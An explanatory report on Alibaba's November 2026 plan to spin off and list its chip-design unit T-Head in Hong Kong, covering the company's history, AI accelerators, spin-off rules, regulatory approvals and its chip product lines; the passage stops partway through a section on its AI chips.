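# Alibaba's plan to list its chip unit T-Head in Hong Kong

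## What is T-Head, and what does it mean to spin it off?

On 10 November 2026 Alibaba, the Chinese online-retail and cloud-computing group, announced a plan to list its chip designer, T-Head, as a separate company on the Hong Kong stock exchange. T-Head had applied confidentially two months earlier, and Alibaba expects to keep control of it after the listing.

Alibaba was founded in 1999, and most people in China know it through Taobao and Tmall, two shopping platforms on which other merchants sell their goods. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, describes the group as the world's largest retail commerce business by gross merchandise value, citing the research firm Analysys. Gross merchandise value is the total price of everything merchants sell through the platforms, so it is much larger than Alibaba's own revenue.

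Cloud computing has more to do with T-Head. Alibaba rents out computing power and storage in its data centers, and the research firm Gartner ranked it fourth in the world and first in Asia Pacific by 2025 revenue from that basic kind of service. Alibaba also develops Qwen, a family of large AI models that it offers to companies through its cloud and to the public through an app. It counted more than 295 million monthly users of consumer Qwen in March 2026. (Alibaba picked which rankings and counts to print, so they are a rough guide to size and no more than that.)

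In short, a shopping company owns a chip designer because its cloud business and AI models use very large numbers of AI chips. Demand is also rising fast. In the first three months of 2026, the cloud division's revenue from outside customers grew 40% from a year earlier, and AI products made up 30% of that revenue. Management describes chips and cloud as the bottom layer of a single structure, with models and applications on top. It wants T-Head to design its chips together with the cloud hardware and the Qwen models, so that models cost less to run.

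### Where T-Head came from

Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by merging a group of engineers from C-Sky Microsystems, a chip-design house it had bought that year, with the chip research unit of the DAMO Academy, its research institute. Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026) gives this account, and Chinese reports agree. 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴：拟分拆平头哥赴港独立上市* (2026) adds that T-Head at first worked mainly for Alibaba's own businesses and was meant to reduce Alibaba's dependence on outside chip suppliers.

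T-Head designs chips but does not manufacture them, so the headlines that often call it a chipmaker are a little misleading. Its engineers decide which circuits a chip contains and how to arrange them, then check the design in simulation. The result is a set of patterns, which a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, prints onto silicon in a plant that can cost billions of dollars. Alibaba calls T-Head "our chip design subsidiary" in its annual report. On the same page, it says T-Head has brought its main AI chip "into production at scale", but that production happens in another company's factory. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, works the same way. Because T-Head relies on a foundry, it cannot decide on its own how many chips it will have available to sell.

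### The company behind the name

T-Head's Chinese name is Pingtouge, literally "flat-headed brother", a nickname for the honey badger. It appears as 平头哥 in mainland sources and 平頭哥 in Hong Kong documents. The company that has applied to list is T-Head (Shanghai) Technology (平头哥（上海）技术股份有限公司), which Alibaba wholly owns. Its full name appears in Alibaba's stock-exchange announcement of 10 November, *建议分拆平头哥于香港联合交易所有限公司主板独立上市* (2026).

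Several similar company names appear in the Chinese press. *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO* (杨, 2026) covers T-Head Semiconductor Co., Ltd. and lists its registration date as 31 October 2018. 华尔街见闻's undated *阿里旗下平头哥半导体增资至10亿元*, which is based on company-register data, mentions two more Shanghai companies.

| Name in English | Name in Chinese | What sources report about it |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Shanghai) Technology | 平头哥（上海）技术股份有限公司 | The applicant; Alibaba owns 100% |
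| T-Head Semiconductor Co., Ltd. | 平头哥半导体有限公司 | On the register since 31 October 2018; Alibaba owns 100% |
| T-Head (Shanghai) Semiconductor Technology | 平头哥（上海）半导体技术有限公司 | Founded November 2018; raised its registered capital from 300 million to 1 billion yuan |
| T-Head (Shanghai) Electronic Technology | 平头哥（上海）电子技术有限公司 | Sole owner of T-Head (Shanghai) Semiconductor Technology |

It is unclear how the four companies fit together. In its announcement, Alibaba defines the "T-Head group" only as the applicant and its subsidiaries. It also says the applicant has converted into a joint-stock company, the form of Chinese company that can sell shares to the public. Such a conversion adds the Chinese words for "joint-stock" to a company's name, so one of the older companies in the table may be the applicant under its former name. Until there is a prospectus, it would be a mistake to treat any one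 company's registered capital as a fact about the business investors will be able to buy.

It is also unclear what the applicant owns. 杨 describes T-Head as making chips both for data centers and for devices, such as processors for connected appliances and radio tags. 袁 (2026), in *阿里全资子公司平头哥拟赴港独立上市*, covers only the data-center business: AI chips, server processors, and chips for networking and storage. That business is plainly the attraction for investors, but only the prospectus can show whether the listing also includes the device business.

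### AI accelerators, training and inference

The most important of these products is the AI accelerator, a chip built to run the large parallel calculations of AI models. (The press mostly writes "AI chip", and Alibaba calls T-Head's a GPU, short for graphics processing unit, because chips of this type began as hardware for drawing images.)

An AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, and running it is mostly a matter of multiplying and adding. In a typical step the computer takes a list of input values $x$ and a table of parameters $W$, and for each row $i$ of the table it works out

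$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$$

If the table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, this takes 100 million multiplications. But no row depends on the result of any other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on many rows at once. The central processor of an ordinary computer is designed to carry out varied instructions quickly, one after another. It has far fewer arithmetic units, so it does the same calculation much more slowly.

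Accelerators do two different jobs. The first is training, which sets a model's parameters from data. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with the actual fragment, then adjusts each parameter to reduce the error. This repeats over trillions of fragments. For a leading model, thousands of accelerators work on the same parameters for weeks and have to keep exchanging results, so slow links between the chips can waste much of their speed.

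Inference runs the finished model for users. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answer fragment by fragment, using roughly a third of the arithmetic that training needs for the same amount of text. Users' requests do not depend on each other, so a cloud company can divide the work among many separate groups of chips. To produce each new fragment, however, a chip has to read parameters from memory again, and memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference as long as people use the model, and that cost grows with every user.

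A chip can therefore be good value for inference but a poor choice for training a leading model. Alibaba says T-Head's accelerator can handle work "from training and fine-tuning to inference". Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. Alibaba's claim doesn't establish how quickly or cheaply the chip does these jobs compared with a rival's chip.

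### Selling shares in a subsidiary

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, when it lists on a stock exchange. Who receives the money depends on whose shares are sold. Suppose a parent owns all 100 shares of a subsidiary. If the subsidiary creates and sells 25 new shares, it receives the cash, and the parent owns 100 of 125 shares, or 80%. If the parent instead sells 20 of its own shares, it also keeps 80%, but the cash goes to the parent. Alibaba says one reason for the listing is that T-Head could raise its own money, which fits better with a sale of new shares.

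T-Head's shares would be H shares, which are shares of a company incorporated in mainland China and listed in Hong Kong. Investors buy and sell them in Hong Kong dollars. Alibaba's own shares also trade in Hong Kong, but they are not H shares because Alibaba is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. An investor who held both would therefore own shares in two companies governed by different company laws. Alibaba plans to offer some of the H shares to the Hong Kong public and place others with institutions and professional investors.

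The word "spin-off" may cause confusion, because in American usage it normally means that a parent company gives its shares in a subsidiary to its own shareholders, in proportion to their existing holdings. eBay did this with the payments company PayPal in 2015. eBay's shareholders kept their eBay shares and received PayPal shares without paying for them, so the spin-off raised no money. eBay no longer controlled PayPal afterward.

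Hong Kong uses "spin-off" more broadly, to mean the separate listing of part of a listed company's business, whether or not the parent gives up control. Alibaba's proposal for T-Head is close to what American bankers call a carve-out. Outside investors would buy some of the shares, Alibaba would keep a controlling stake, and Alibaba's shareholders would receive no T-Head shares.

Alibaba's shareholders will still own part of T-Head indirectly, through Alibaba, but they will have no priority in buying its new shares. Under Practice Note 15, the Hong Kong exchange's rules for a listed company that wants to list part of its business separately, the parent should normally give its shareholders an assured claim on shares in the new company, either by distributing existing shares or by letting them apply ahead of other buyers. Alibaba asked the exchange to waive this requirement, and the exchange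 agreed. Among its reasons, Alibaba cites in the announcement that American securities law would have required T-Head to register an offering in the United States, and that mainland law locks up shares issued before an IPO, which makes distributing them impractical.

The Hong Kong term "spin-off" is so broad that the parent may or may not keep control, and Alibaba has proposed both kinds. In 2023 it planned to list Cainiao, its logistics company, in which it then held 69.54%. It would have kept more than 50%, so Cainiao would have remained a subsidiary, according to The Young Reporter's *Alibaba logistics arm to come under separate listing at HKEX* (2023). Alibaba dropped that listing in 2024. Alibaba's *Proposed Spin-Off and Separate Listing of Banma Network Technology Co., Ltd* (2025) used the same term for a company that develops software for cars, but Alibaba would hold only "over 30%"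 of it, according to investingLive's *Alibaba plans Hong Kong spin-off of Banma Network Technology* (2025). A stake of that size may give a shareholder considerable influence, but it is not a majority.

T-Head's case looks like Cainiao's. Alibaba expects T-Head to remain its subsidiary after the listing, according to the announcement extract in 第一财经's *阿里巴巴：拟分拆平头哥于香港联交所主板独立上市* (2026). A subsidiary is a company that its parent controls, usually with more than half of the votes. Alibaba would still count all of T-Head's revenue in its own accounts, but it would list separately the share of profit that belongs to the other owners, called minority shareholders. They could sell their shares on the exchange, but Alibaba could outvote them on most questions. Alibaba has not yet decided how many shares to offer or how far its own stake will fall from 100%.

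## What did Alibaba disclose in November 2026?

Alibaba published its plan for T-Head on the evening of 10 November 2026, in a short announcement to the Hong Kong exchange. It also filed the text with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because its shares trade in New York. TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026) links to that filing. Until then, most public information about a T-Head listing had come from journalists' unnamed sources. Where the announcement differs from those earlier reports, it is the better evidence, because Alibaba answers to regulators for what it tells the exchange.

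### The application

On 11 September 2026, T-Head (Shanghai) Technology submitted Form A1, the application form that opens the Hong Kong exchange's review of a new listing. It wants to list its H shares on the Main Board, the exchange's principal market. T-Head filed confidentially, so the public did not see the draft prospectus it gave the exchange.

According to the announcement, Alibaba put the spin-off to the exchange under Practice Note 15, the exchange confirmed that it could proceed, and T-Head "therefore" (因此) submitted its form on 11 September. Taken literally, this means the exchange gave its confirmation by 11 September, about two months before the public heard of it.

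The exchange's confirmation lets Alibaba go ahead with the spin-off, but it does not admit T-Head's shares to trading. Yicai Global wrote that T-Head "has successfully filed for a spin-off listing", which is true only in the sense that T-Head submitted its application.

### What Alibaba plans, and what it has left open

Alibaba calls the planned sale to the Hong Kong public and to professional investors a "global offering". In most large Hong Kong IPOs the placing with institutions is much the bigger part, and the orders that they submit largely determine the price. ("Global" refers to who can buy. Alibaba proposes to list the shares only in Hong Kong.)

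In the announcement, Alibaba also promotes T-Head as a leading Chinese "full-stack" supplier of data-center chips, according to the summary in 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴：拟分拆平头哥赴港独立上市，已于9月11日秘密递交上市申请* (2026). "Full-stack" here means that T-Head designs chips for computing, storage and networking, the three product groups that 红星新闻's *阿里巴巴拟分拆平头哥赴港独立上市，已于9月11日递交上市申请* (2026) lists. The description leaves out T-Head's chips for devices, a small clue that the listing may leave them out too.

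Alibaba expects T-Head to remain its subsidiary but has not promised this. It gives the usual warning that actual results may differ from its forward-looking statements, and it accepts no duty to update them beyond what the law requires. It has not yet settled the offering's size, the offering's structure or its own final stake.

The size of the offering would not be enough to work out the stake. Suppose T-Head sells new shares worth $R$, Alibaba sells none of its own, and the whole company is worth $P$ immediately afterward. Alibaba's remaining stake $s$ is then

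$$s = 1 - \frac{R}{P}$$

Alibaba would keep 80% of T-Head if the unit raised $2 billion and was worth $10 billion after the sale, and 95% if it raised the same amount and was worth $40 billion. Alibaba would comfortably control T-Head in both cases, so readers can infer very little about the amount raised or the valuation from its expectation that T-Head will remain a subsidiary.

Alibaba expects the T-Head spin-off to fall below 5% on every ratio the exchange uses to classify a listed company's transactions. These ratios compare the assets, profits, revenue and price involved with the size of the company itself, but the figure is a more limited guide to the spin-off's scale than it looks. A transaction that reaches 5% on any ratio becomes "discloseable" and carries extra reporting duties. Alibaba's shareholders would have to vote on the spin-off if a ratio reached 25%.

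As long as Alibaba keeps T-Head in its consolidated accounts, the calculation counts only the share of T-Head that Alibaba gives up, so a ratio below 5% does not mean that T-Head makes up less than 5% of Alibaba. If T-Head held 10% of the group's assets and outside investors bought a fifth of T-Head, the asset ratio would be 2%.

Alibaba also says it wants to list T-Head mainly so that investors can value the unit separately and T-Head can raise money in its own name. The listing still requires approval by the exchange's Listing Committee, a filing with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, and final decisions by Alibaba and T-Head. Alibaba could therefore withdraw even if every regulator agrees, and it has already abandoned a similar plan for Cainiao. Alibaba says it cannot assure investors that the spin-off will take place, or when.

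### From the first reports to the announcement

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Alibaba was preparing to take T-Head public. According to Bloomberg's sources, as cited in TrendForce's *Alibaba Chip Unit T-Head Reportedly Eyes Spinoff & IPO* (2026), Alibaba would first restructure T-Head so that employees owned part of it, then explore an IPO. The sources said the work was at an early stage, with no clear timing or settled valuation.

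Other journalists reported a firmer commitment. Cheng's *Alibaba clears public listing plan for chip unit T-Head* cites people familiar with the matter who said that Alibaba finalized a decision on 22 January to support an independent listing. Caixin's *Alibaba Plans Spinoff of Chip Arm T-Head Amid AI Boom* (2026) reports that a person close to Alibaba confirmed the plan the same day and said T-Head had shipped more AI chips in 2025 than any other Chinese GPU designer. This person seems to have wanted T-Head to make a good impression, and may have had permission to talk. The accounts are compatible, since a company can decide to support a listing long before it knows how or when to carry it out.

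On an earnings call in March 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did not rule out a separate listing for T-Head but gave no definite timetable, according to *阿里巴巴，重磅消息！* (China Fund News, 2026). T-Head submitted its listing application six months later.

T-Head (Shanghai) Semiconductor Technology also more than tripled its registered capital in this period, apparently in June 2026. The increase is weak evidence of preparation for the IPO. Registered capital is the amount that a company's owners commit to put in, and a parent may raise it simply because the business needs money. It is also unclear whether this company is the one that later applied to list.

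According to 中国基金报, a foreign press report had said by early November, citing people familiar with the matter, that T-Head had filed confidentially in Hong Kong and planned to hold its IPO in 2027. Alibaba had not confirmed any of this at the time. On 10 November it confirmed the filing but did not confirm the 2027 date.

Alibaba does not explain why it waited two months and then made the application public. The leak may be part of the reason, because Hong Kong law allows a listed company to withhold some price-sensitive plans while they remain confidential, and that protection is hard to rely on once the press has reported them.

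### The reported date and size

The evidence for the reported offering size of US$2 billion to US$3 billion is thin. The figure appears, along with the 2027 date, in 新浪网's *传阿里平头哥秘密递交港交所 IPO 申请，国产 AI 芯片巨头要登陆港股* (2026), which reposts an article by 盈科国际资本, a firm that offers services to companies listing abroad. The firm attributes the range only to "market news". The original source appears to be a report by IFR, a trade publication on capital markets, but 盈科国际资本 does not name it. The repost went online on the morning of 11 November but still says that Alibaba declined to respond, so the firm evidently wrote the article before the announcement and did not update it.

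The date is somewhat better supported than the amount. 中国基金报 also mentions 2027, and according to the headline of 杨's report, T-Head plans a Hong Kong IPO "next year". These reports may all come from a single source. Still, whoever spoke to the press was right about the confidential filing before Alibaba acknowledged it, and may well have known the intended timetable too. A 2027 listing would also fit an application made in September 2026.

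The US$2 billion to US$3 billion range is best treated as a rough indication of what people near the deal had in mind. Alibaba says it has not settled the size, and companies often change the size of an IPO in its last weeks, when they know what investors will pay. The 5% test does not help much in estimating the size. When the price of the deal is compared with the parent's market value, a US$3 billion sale stays below 5% for any parent worth more than US$60 billion. Alibaba is worth far more than that, so a much larger offering could also stay below 5% on this measure.

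### Did employees become part-owners?

Bloomberg's sources expected employees to own part of T-Head before an IPO. By 10 November this had not happened, at least in the company that has applied to list, which Alibaba's announcement defines as a wholly owned subsidiary at that date. The applicant's conversion into a joint-stock company does not imply that it has new shareholders, because Chinese law has allowed a single founder to set up such a company since July 2024.

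Alibaba may have dropped the idea or postponed it until closer to the IPO. Or T-Head's engineers may already hold options or other rights to receive shares later. Alibaba would still own 100% until they used those rights, but new investors would care about them because each share issued to an employee would reduce everyone else's percentage. 盈科国际资本 lists better incentives for employees among the benefits of a listing, which fits with a postponed plan, but this is the firm's own reasoning and it cites no one at Alibaba or T-Head.

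### The share-price reaction

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell 2.9% on 10 November, but not in response to the spin-off announcement, which came after trading had closed. Trading in Hong Kong ends shortly after 4 p.m., and the news agency 财联社 published its one-line flash, *阿里巴巴公告* (2026), at 8:38 p.m. Other Chinese outlets also report that the announcement came in the evening. Investors could not trade on the news in Hong Kong until 11 November.

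The first reaction came in premarket trading in New York. At 9:04 p.m. Chinese time, 新浪网's *阿里巴巴美股盘前上涨！平头哥启动港股上市，国内AI芯片龙头独立资本化* (2026) reported that Alibaba's US shares had turned upward and were almost 1% higher. About twenty minutes later, the newspaper 21世纪经济报道 ran the headline *阿里巴巴拟分拆平头哥赴港独立上市，美股盘前急升* (2026), which ends with "US shares jump before the open", an overstatement if the rise was still near 1%.

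The response had been larger in January, when Alibaba's US shares rose 4.6% in pre-market trading after Bloomberg's report, according to GMT Eight's *Alibaba's New Frontier* (2026). A smaller move in November makes sense, because investors had known about the plan for almost ten months and had probably heard about the filing a few days earlier. Neither percentage is a good measure of the listing's value to Alibaba's shareholders. Few shares trade before the market opens, so a few orders can move the price, and other news about Alibaba or Chinese technology stocks may have contributed on either day.

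## What has the Hong Kong exchange cleared, and which approvals remain?

The Hong Kong exchange has agreed that Alibaba may spin off T-Head but has not yet approved T-Head's listing. The listing depends on T-Head's own application and on a filing with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the mainland's securities regulator.

Consent to a spin-off does not guarantee a listing. Alibaba announced a listing of Cainiao under Practice Note 15 in *Proposed Spin-off and Separate Listing of Cainiao Smart Logistics Network Limited* (2023), but later dropped the plan.

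### What Practice Note 15 asks of Alibaba and T-Head

The Hong Kong exchange's *Practice Note 15*, which dates from 1997, sets out principles, and the exchange keeps "an absolute discretion" to accept or reject a proposal or to attach special conditions. Alibaba has not disclosed any conditions for T-Head.

Some of the tests are easy for Alibaba to meet. The exchange does not normally consider a spin-off within three years of the parent's own listing, and Alibaba has traded in Hong Kong since 2019. The parent must also keep enough business to qualify for a listing without counting its stake in the subsidiary, because the exchange does not want one business to support two listings. A parent that misses the usual profit requirement because of a market slump can ask for leniency, but it still needs total profits of HK$80 million (about US$10 million) over three years. Alibaba normally earns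 tens of billions of yuan a year. It expects to keep its primary listings in Hong Kong and New York.

T-Head must meet the same entry requirements as any other newcomer to the Main Board. It does not have to be profitable, because one of the exchange's three financial tests requires only a market value of at least HK$4 billion (about US$510 million) and revenue of at least HK$500 million in the latest year. The reported offering alone would be worth several times that minimum market value. T-Head's revenue is not public, but the exchange also has a separate route for "specialist technology" companies that are too young to pass any of the three tests. Alibaba has not said which route T-Head is using.

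The independence test is harder to judge. The practice note requires T-Head's business to be clearly separate from the business Alibaba keeps, and T-Head must be able to function without Alibaba. The two companies can share some directors, but T-Head's managers must be able to act for T-Head when the interests of its shareholders as a whole conflict with Alibaba's. T-Head should also run its own essential administration, though the exchange is flexible about sharing services such as company secretaries.

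T-Head's chip design business is clearly different from Alibaba's online retail and cloud businesses, but the two companies are closely linked. T-Head started as an in-house supplier, and Alibaba wants its chips, cloud hardware and Qwen models designed together. Alibaba has not published the names of T-Head's directors or the terms on which T-Head sells to the rest of the group, so outsiders can't yet apply this test properly. The exchange presumably found the proposed arrangements good enough to let the spin-off proceed, but T-Head will have to describe them in detail in its prospectus.

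Conflicts are most likely over prices. Suppose Alibaba owns 80% of T-Head and buys chips from it for 100 million yuan less than another customer would pay. Ignoring tax, Alibaba saves 100 million yuan as a customer and loses 80 million as an owner, so it gains 20 million at the expense of T-Head's minority shareholders. For this reason, the practice note requires dealings between parent and subsidiary to follow the exchange's rules on connected transactions, which are deals between a listed company and insiders such as its controlling shareholder. These rules generally require a written agreement and a yearly cap for regular sales, and a vote from which the controlling shareholder abstains for large deals. The exchange often waives parts of this for a new listing, but under the practice note, a waiver must not leave the relationship "unduly artificial or difficult to monitor".

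The spin-off must also bring clear commercial benefits to both companies without harming the parent's shareholders. Alibaba has described these benefits, but it wants approval and so has reason to present them favorably.

The expected size ratios are too low to give Alibaba's shareholders a vote on the plan. With a vote, they would have received a full circular on the spin-off and an independent financial adviser's opinion, but they have only a short announcement.

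### No guaranteed shares for Alibaba's investors

Because of the exchange's waiver, Alibaba's shareholders have no priority claim (an "assured entitlement" in the practice note) on T-Head shares. This affects holders of Alibaba's New York shares as well as its Hong Kong shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alibaba wins waiver from giving shareholders guaranteed chip unit IPO shares*). Shareholders eligible for the Hong Kong public offering may still apply on the same terms as everyone else.

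How much does this cost them? They keep their indirect stake in T-Head through Alibaba, so they lose only if T-Head sells its new shares too cheaply. Suppose T-Head raises an amount $R$ at a price that values the whole company at $P$ after the sale, and the market then values it at $V$. The gain to the buyers, which comes at Alibaba's expense, is

$$R\left(\frac{V}{P} - 1\right)$$

If T-Head raised $2 billion and its shares then rose by 30%, the buyers would gain $600 million. An assured entitlement covering a tenth of the offering would have given Alibaba's shareholders $60 million of that. That is little for a company of Alibaba's size, which makes the waiver easier to defend, though popular IPOs can rise by much more than 30%.

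Alibaba had obtained the same kind of waiver earlier in 2026 for a real estate investment trust, which owns property and sells units to investors. According to its announcement of 27 April 2026, Alibaba planned to place a logistics park in Jiaxing, Zhejiang province, in a trust listed in Shenzhen. The Hong Kong exchange cleared that spin-off on 13 March and waived the assured entitlement.

In that case, Alibaba argued that mainland law made an entitlement unworkable. Only investors with certain mainland accounts could hold the units, and Alibaba could not tell which of its shareholders qualified, because most hold their shares through central nominees. The trust could not give anyone preference in its public offering. Alibaba also could not hand out its own units, because the rules required it to keep 20% of the trust's units for at least five years and any units above that for at least three.

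The trust is a useful precedent, but the case for skipping a priority offering was stronger there. T-Head's shares will trade in Hong Kong, where many of Alibaba's shareholders already have accounts, and Alibaba's argument against a priority offering is mainly about the cost of registering it in the United States. The practice note also allows minority shareholders to vote to give up an entitlement, but Alibaba went to the exchange instead, and the exchange accepted its reasons. A listed parent with many American shareholders could probably make the same argument about almost any Hong Kong spin-off.

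### How T-Head could file out of sight

T-Head's draft prospectus is still confidential because the exchange changed its rules on 24 July 2026, seven weeks before T-Head applied. When Alibaba filed to list Cainiao in September 2023, the public could read a draft prospectus the same day.

Until July 2026, most applicants had to publish their draft when they submitted Form A1. The exceptions were some companies already listed abroad, biotechnology companies, specialist technology companies, and companies with individual waivers. Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin applied under these rules in January 2026. HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026) extended confidential filing to every new applicant, with immediate effect, and renamed it "non-public filing". T-Head might have qualified before as a specialist technology company, but after the change it no longer needed to.

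The exchange also changed the Practice Note 15 rule on when a parent must announce its subsidiary's listing application. The parent used to have to announce it by the time the subsidiary submitted Form A1. It can now wait until the subsidiary publishes its post-hearing document, a nearly final draft prospectus released after the Listing Committee has considered the application. The parent must announce earlier if news leaks or its share price moves sharply without explanation.

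The rules therefore allowed Alibaba's two months of silence, at least until the press reported the filing in early November. That leak is a likelier reason for the announcement than the post-hearing document, which was probably still months away. The leak did not force T-Head to publish its draft as well. The exchange could have required publication under its earlier guidance on lost confidentiality, but it dropped that guidance in July.

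T-Head may publish an updated draft at any time, but it must publish the post-hearing document before it gives professional investors a preliminary prospectus or starts collecting their orders, whichever comes first. On the same day it must name the banks leading the offering, as Morgan Lewis' *HKEX Adopts Proposed Amendments to Listing Framework Following Competitiveness Review* (2026) explains.

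In the exchange's consultation, 88% of respondents supported confidential filing for all applicants. Some opponents argued that publishing early drafts lets analysts start work sooner and discourages companies from submitting poor ones. HKEX replied that early drafts change a lot and that the post-hearing document is more reliable, but it declined to set a minimum period between that document and the offering. Biren Technology, a Shanghai designer of AI chips, published its post-hearing document in mid-December 2025 and began trading on 2 January 2026. On a similar schedule, outside investors would have about two weeks to study the first detailed accounts of T-Head to be published.

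### From Form A1 to the first trade

The exchange and Hong Kong's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, first review T-Head's draft application and send rounds of written questions and comments. T-Head answers with its sponsor, the investment bank that prepares the application and vouches for it. Under a timetable they introduced in October 2024, the two regulators aim to spend no more than 40 business days on an application that meets all the requirements, not counting the time T-Head takes to reply.

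The exchange can return an application that is not substantially complete. In July 2026 it returned one from Inner Mongolia Xingye Silver & Tin Mining, which was sponsored by the large Chinese investment bank CICC (Chan, 2026, *Hong Kong exchange returns IPO application sponsored by CICC*). The company planned to reapply by the end of September. A returned applicant must wait eight weeks before reapplying, and since 24 July the exchange also publishes its reasons and the names of the lawyers, accountants and other advisers. Alibaba's November announcement describes T-Head's application as pending, so an early return looks unlikely.

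Under the CSRC's 2023 rules on overseas listings, which also cover Hong Kong, a mainland company must file with the CSRC within three working days of applying to the exchange. The CSRC then has 20 working days to finish once it has complete documents, but the process often takes months because the clock stops while the company answers questions or the CSRC consults other ministries. The CSRC can stop a listing, for example if the authorities decide that it would endanger national security. They will probably examine that risk carefully for T-Head because it designs AI chips.

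With the CSRC's notice, T-Head can go to its hearing before the Listing Committee, the exchange body that decides whether a new applicant may list. The committee can approve the listing, attach conditions, ask for more information or refuse. After approval, T-Head publishes its post-hearing document, meets institutional investors and collects their orders. It then issues the final prospectus, takes applications from the public for a few days and sets the price, after which its shares start trading.

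Two recent chip companies each took about seven months from applying to trading in Hong Kong. GigaDevice, which designs memory chips, applied in June 2025 and started trading in January 2026. Montage Technology, which designs chips that connect memory to processors, applied in July 2025 and started trading in February 2026. At that pace, T-Head would list around April 2027, which fits press reports of an IPO in 2027. T-Head may take longer, though, because both companies already had shares trading in Shanghai and regulators could work from years of published accounts, which T-Head doesn't have.

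T-Head's application would normally lapse after six months, on 11 March 2027. HKEX's *The Exchange to Extend Validity Period of New Listing Applications* (2026) extends this to 12 months for eligible applications that were active on 21 August 2026 or submitted later. That gives T-Head until 11 September 2027, provided that regulators have not suspended their review or sent a letter raising major concerns. If they have, T-Head must resolve the problem within the first six months to get the extra time. Changing sponsor during the extension can also end the application immediately. If the application ends, T-Head can file again, but it would have to update its documents.

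The latest figures in a Hong Kong prospectus also can't normally be more than six months old. Mainland companies close their books at the end of December, so full-year figures for 2026 could be used in a prospectus until the end of June 2027. A spring listing could rely on them, but a listing in the second half of the year would need another audit.

An approved company can still postpone its listing at the last moment. The drug company 和美药业 took subscriptions from 30 October to 4 November 2026 and planned to start trading on 9 November, but it postponed the listing because of market conditions and refunded the applicants, according to 融中财经's *港股IPO大撤单* (2026). It had sought at most about HK$1.04 billion, and four large fund managers had already committed to buy shares. T-Head is far better known, but it would probably seek many times as much money, and Alibaba can wait for a better price.

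### Are regulators being stricter with technology companies?

Νιάκα (2026), in *Alibaba*, places the T-Head plan at a time when regulators are tightening checks on technology IPOs. Good evidence supports this for the mainland exchanges. Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing accepted only six new applications between July and early November, after 242 in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny*. More reviews also ended without a listing, particularly in the chip sector. The rush to apply before the end of June, when companies' year-end accounts become too old, somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the two halves, and falling share prices also contributed to the drop, but six is still very low.

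*港股IPO明显降温 监管整肃骤然升温* (2026), an article in the newspaper 新快报, describes a campaign in Hong Kong against manipulation of IPO subscriptions, along with more pressure on the banks and advisers that bring companies to market. The campaign is not aimed at chip companies. The article's first example is 茶百道, a chain of tea shops whose shares stopped trading over suspected manipulation of its IPO. The campaign could still slow T-Head's listing by making sponsors more cautious, and it may lead to closer checks on who places orders.

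AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the CSRC has also told some law firms it will not approve listings outside the mainland by "red-chip" companies. These companies register offshore, mostly in tax havens, but own businesses in China. T-Head is a mainland company that plans to issue H shares, so the reported ban would not apply to it. Alibaba, a Cayman Islands company, has the structure the CSRC is reportedly rejecting, and listing T-Head in the same form would now look like a serious mistake.

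The CSRC is probably the largest source of uncertainty, though no public report shows that any regulator has raised concerns about T-Head in particular. The CSRC oversees the mainland exchanges that have become much stricter with chip companies, and it can change its policy on overseas listings by telling a few law firms. If chip designers that can't list in Shanghai turn to Hong Kong instead, the CSRC will also have to decide how many of them to let through.

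## What chips does T-Head make, and how well do they perform?

T-Head designs five families of chips for data centers. Alibaba already uses one of them, the Zhenwu line of AI accelerators, to run two of China's largest AI models. The accelerators' speed is hard to judge because nearly all the performance figures come from Alibaba or T-Head, which rarely explain what they measured.

### Five families of chips

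| Family | Job in the data center |
|---|---|
| Zhenwu | AI accelerators, which do the arithmetic of training and inference |
| Yitian | Server processors, which run ordinary software and prepare work for the accelerators |
| ICN Switch | Switches that connect accelerators to one another at very high speed |
| Panmai | Network cards that connect a server to the rest of the data center |
| Zhenyue | Controllers for solid-state drives, which store models and data |

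A data center needs all five kinds of chip. A question sent to an AI model reaches a server through the network card. The server processor splits the text into tokens, the fragments that a model works with, and passes them to a group of accelerators. The accelerators do the arithmetic and exchange results through the switches. Servers load models from the drives and save the progress of training runs to them. Accelerators are usually the most expensive part, and a delay at any other step leaves them idle.

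Alibaba calls T-Head a "full-stack" supplier, a term that refers to the breadth of its chip range. A company that designs all the chips in a system can adjust them to work together and sell the whole system instead of one component. But T-Head still relies on other companies for manufacturing and memory, and its current server processor uses a core design from the British company Arm.

That processor is the Yitian 710, which Alibaba unveiled in 2021. *New Alibaba server chip is a milestone* (Liu and Wu, 2021) reported that Alibaba at first planned to use it only in its own data centers. It has 128 cores and a top speed of 3.2 GHz, according to ITPro's *Alibaba unveils custom Arm-based server chip*. T-Head plans two successors for the third quarter of 2027, the Yitian 720 and 730, and the 730 will be the first with cores of T-Head's own design. T-Head expects the 730 to do up to 1.4 times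 as much work per clock cycle as the 710 on a standard test of ordinary computing. That would be a moderate gain of about 6% a year over six years. A later model, the Yitian 750, should connect directly to Zhenwu chips over T-Head's own links.

The full stack may have a gap until the new processors arrive. Alibaba showed a new server in September 2026, and its press release lists a Zhenwu accelerator, an ICN Switch, a Panmai card and a Zhenyue controller but no Yitian processor, so the server may use another company's processor. LiveNews.co.nz reproduces the release in *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026).

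### From the Hanguang 800 to the V900

T-Head released its first AI chip for the cloud, the Hanguang 800, in 2019. It handled only inference, so Alibaba still needed other chips for training. Large language models made that a serious limitation, and T-Head moved to accelerators that could do both.

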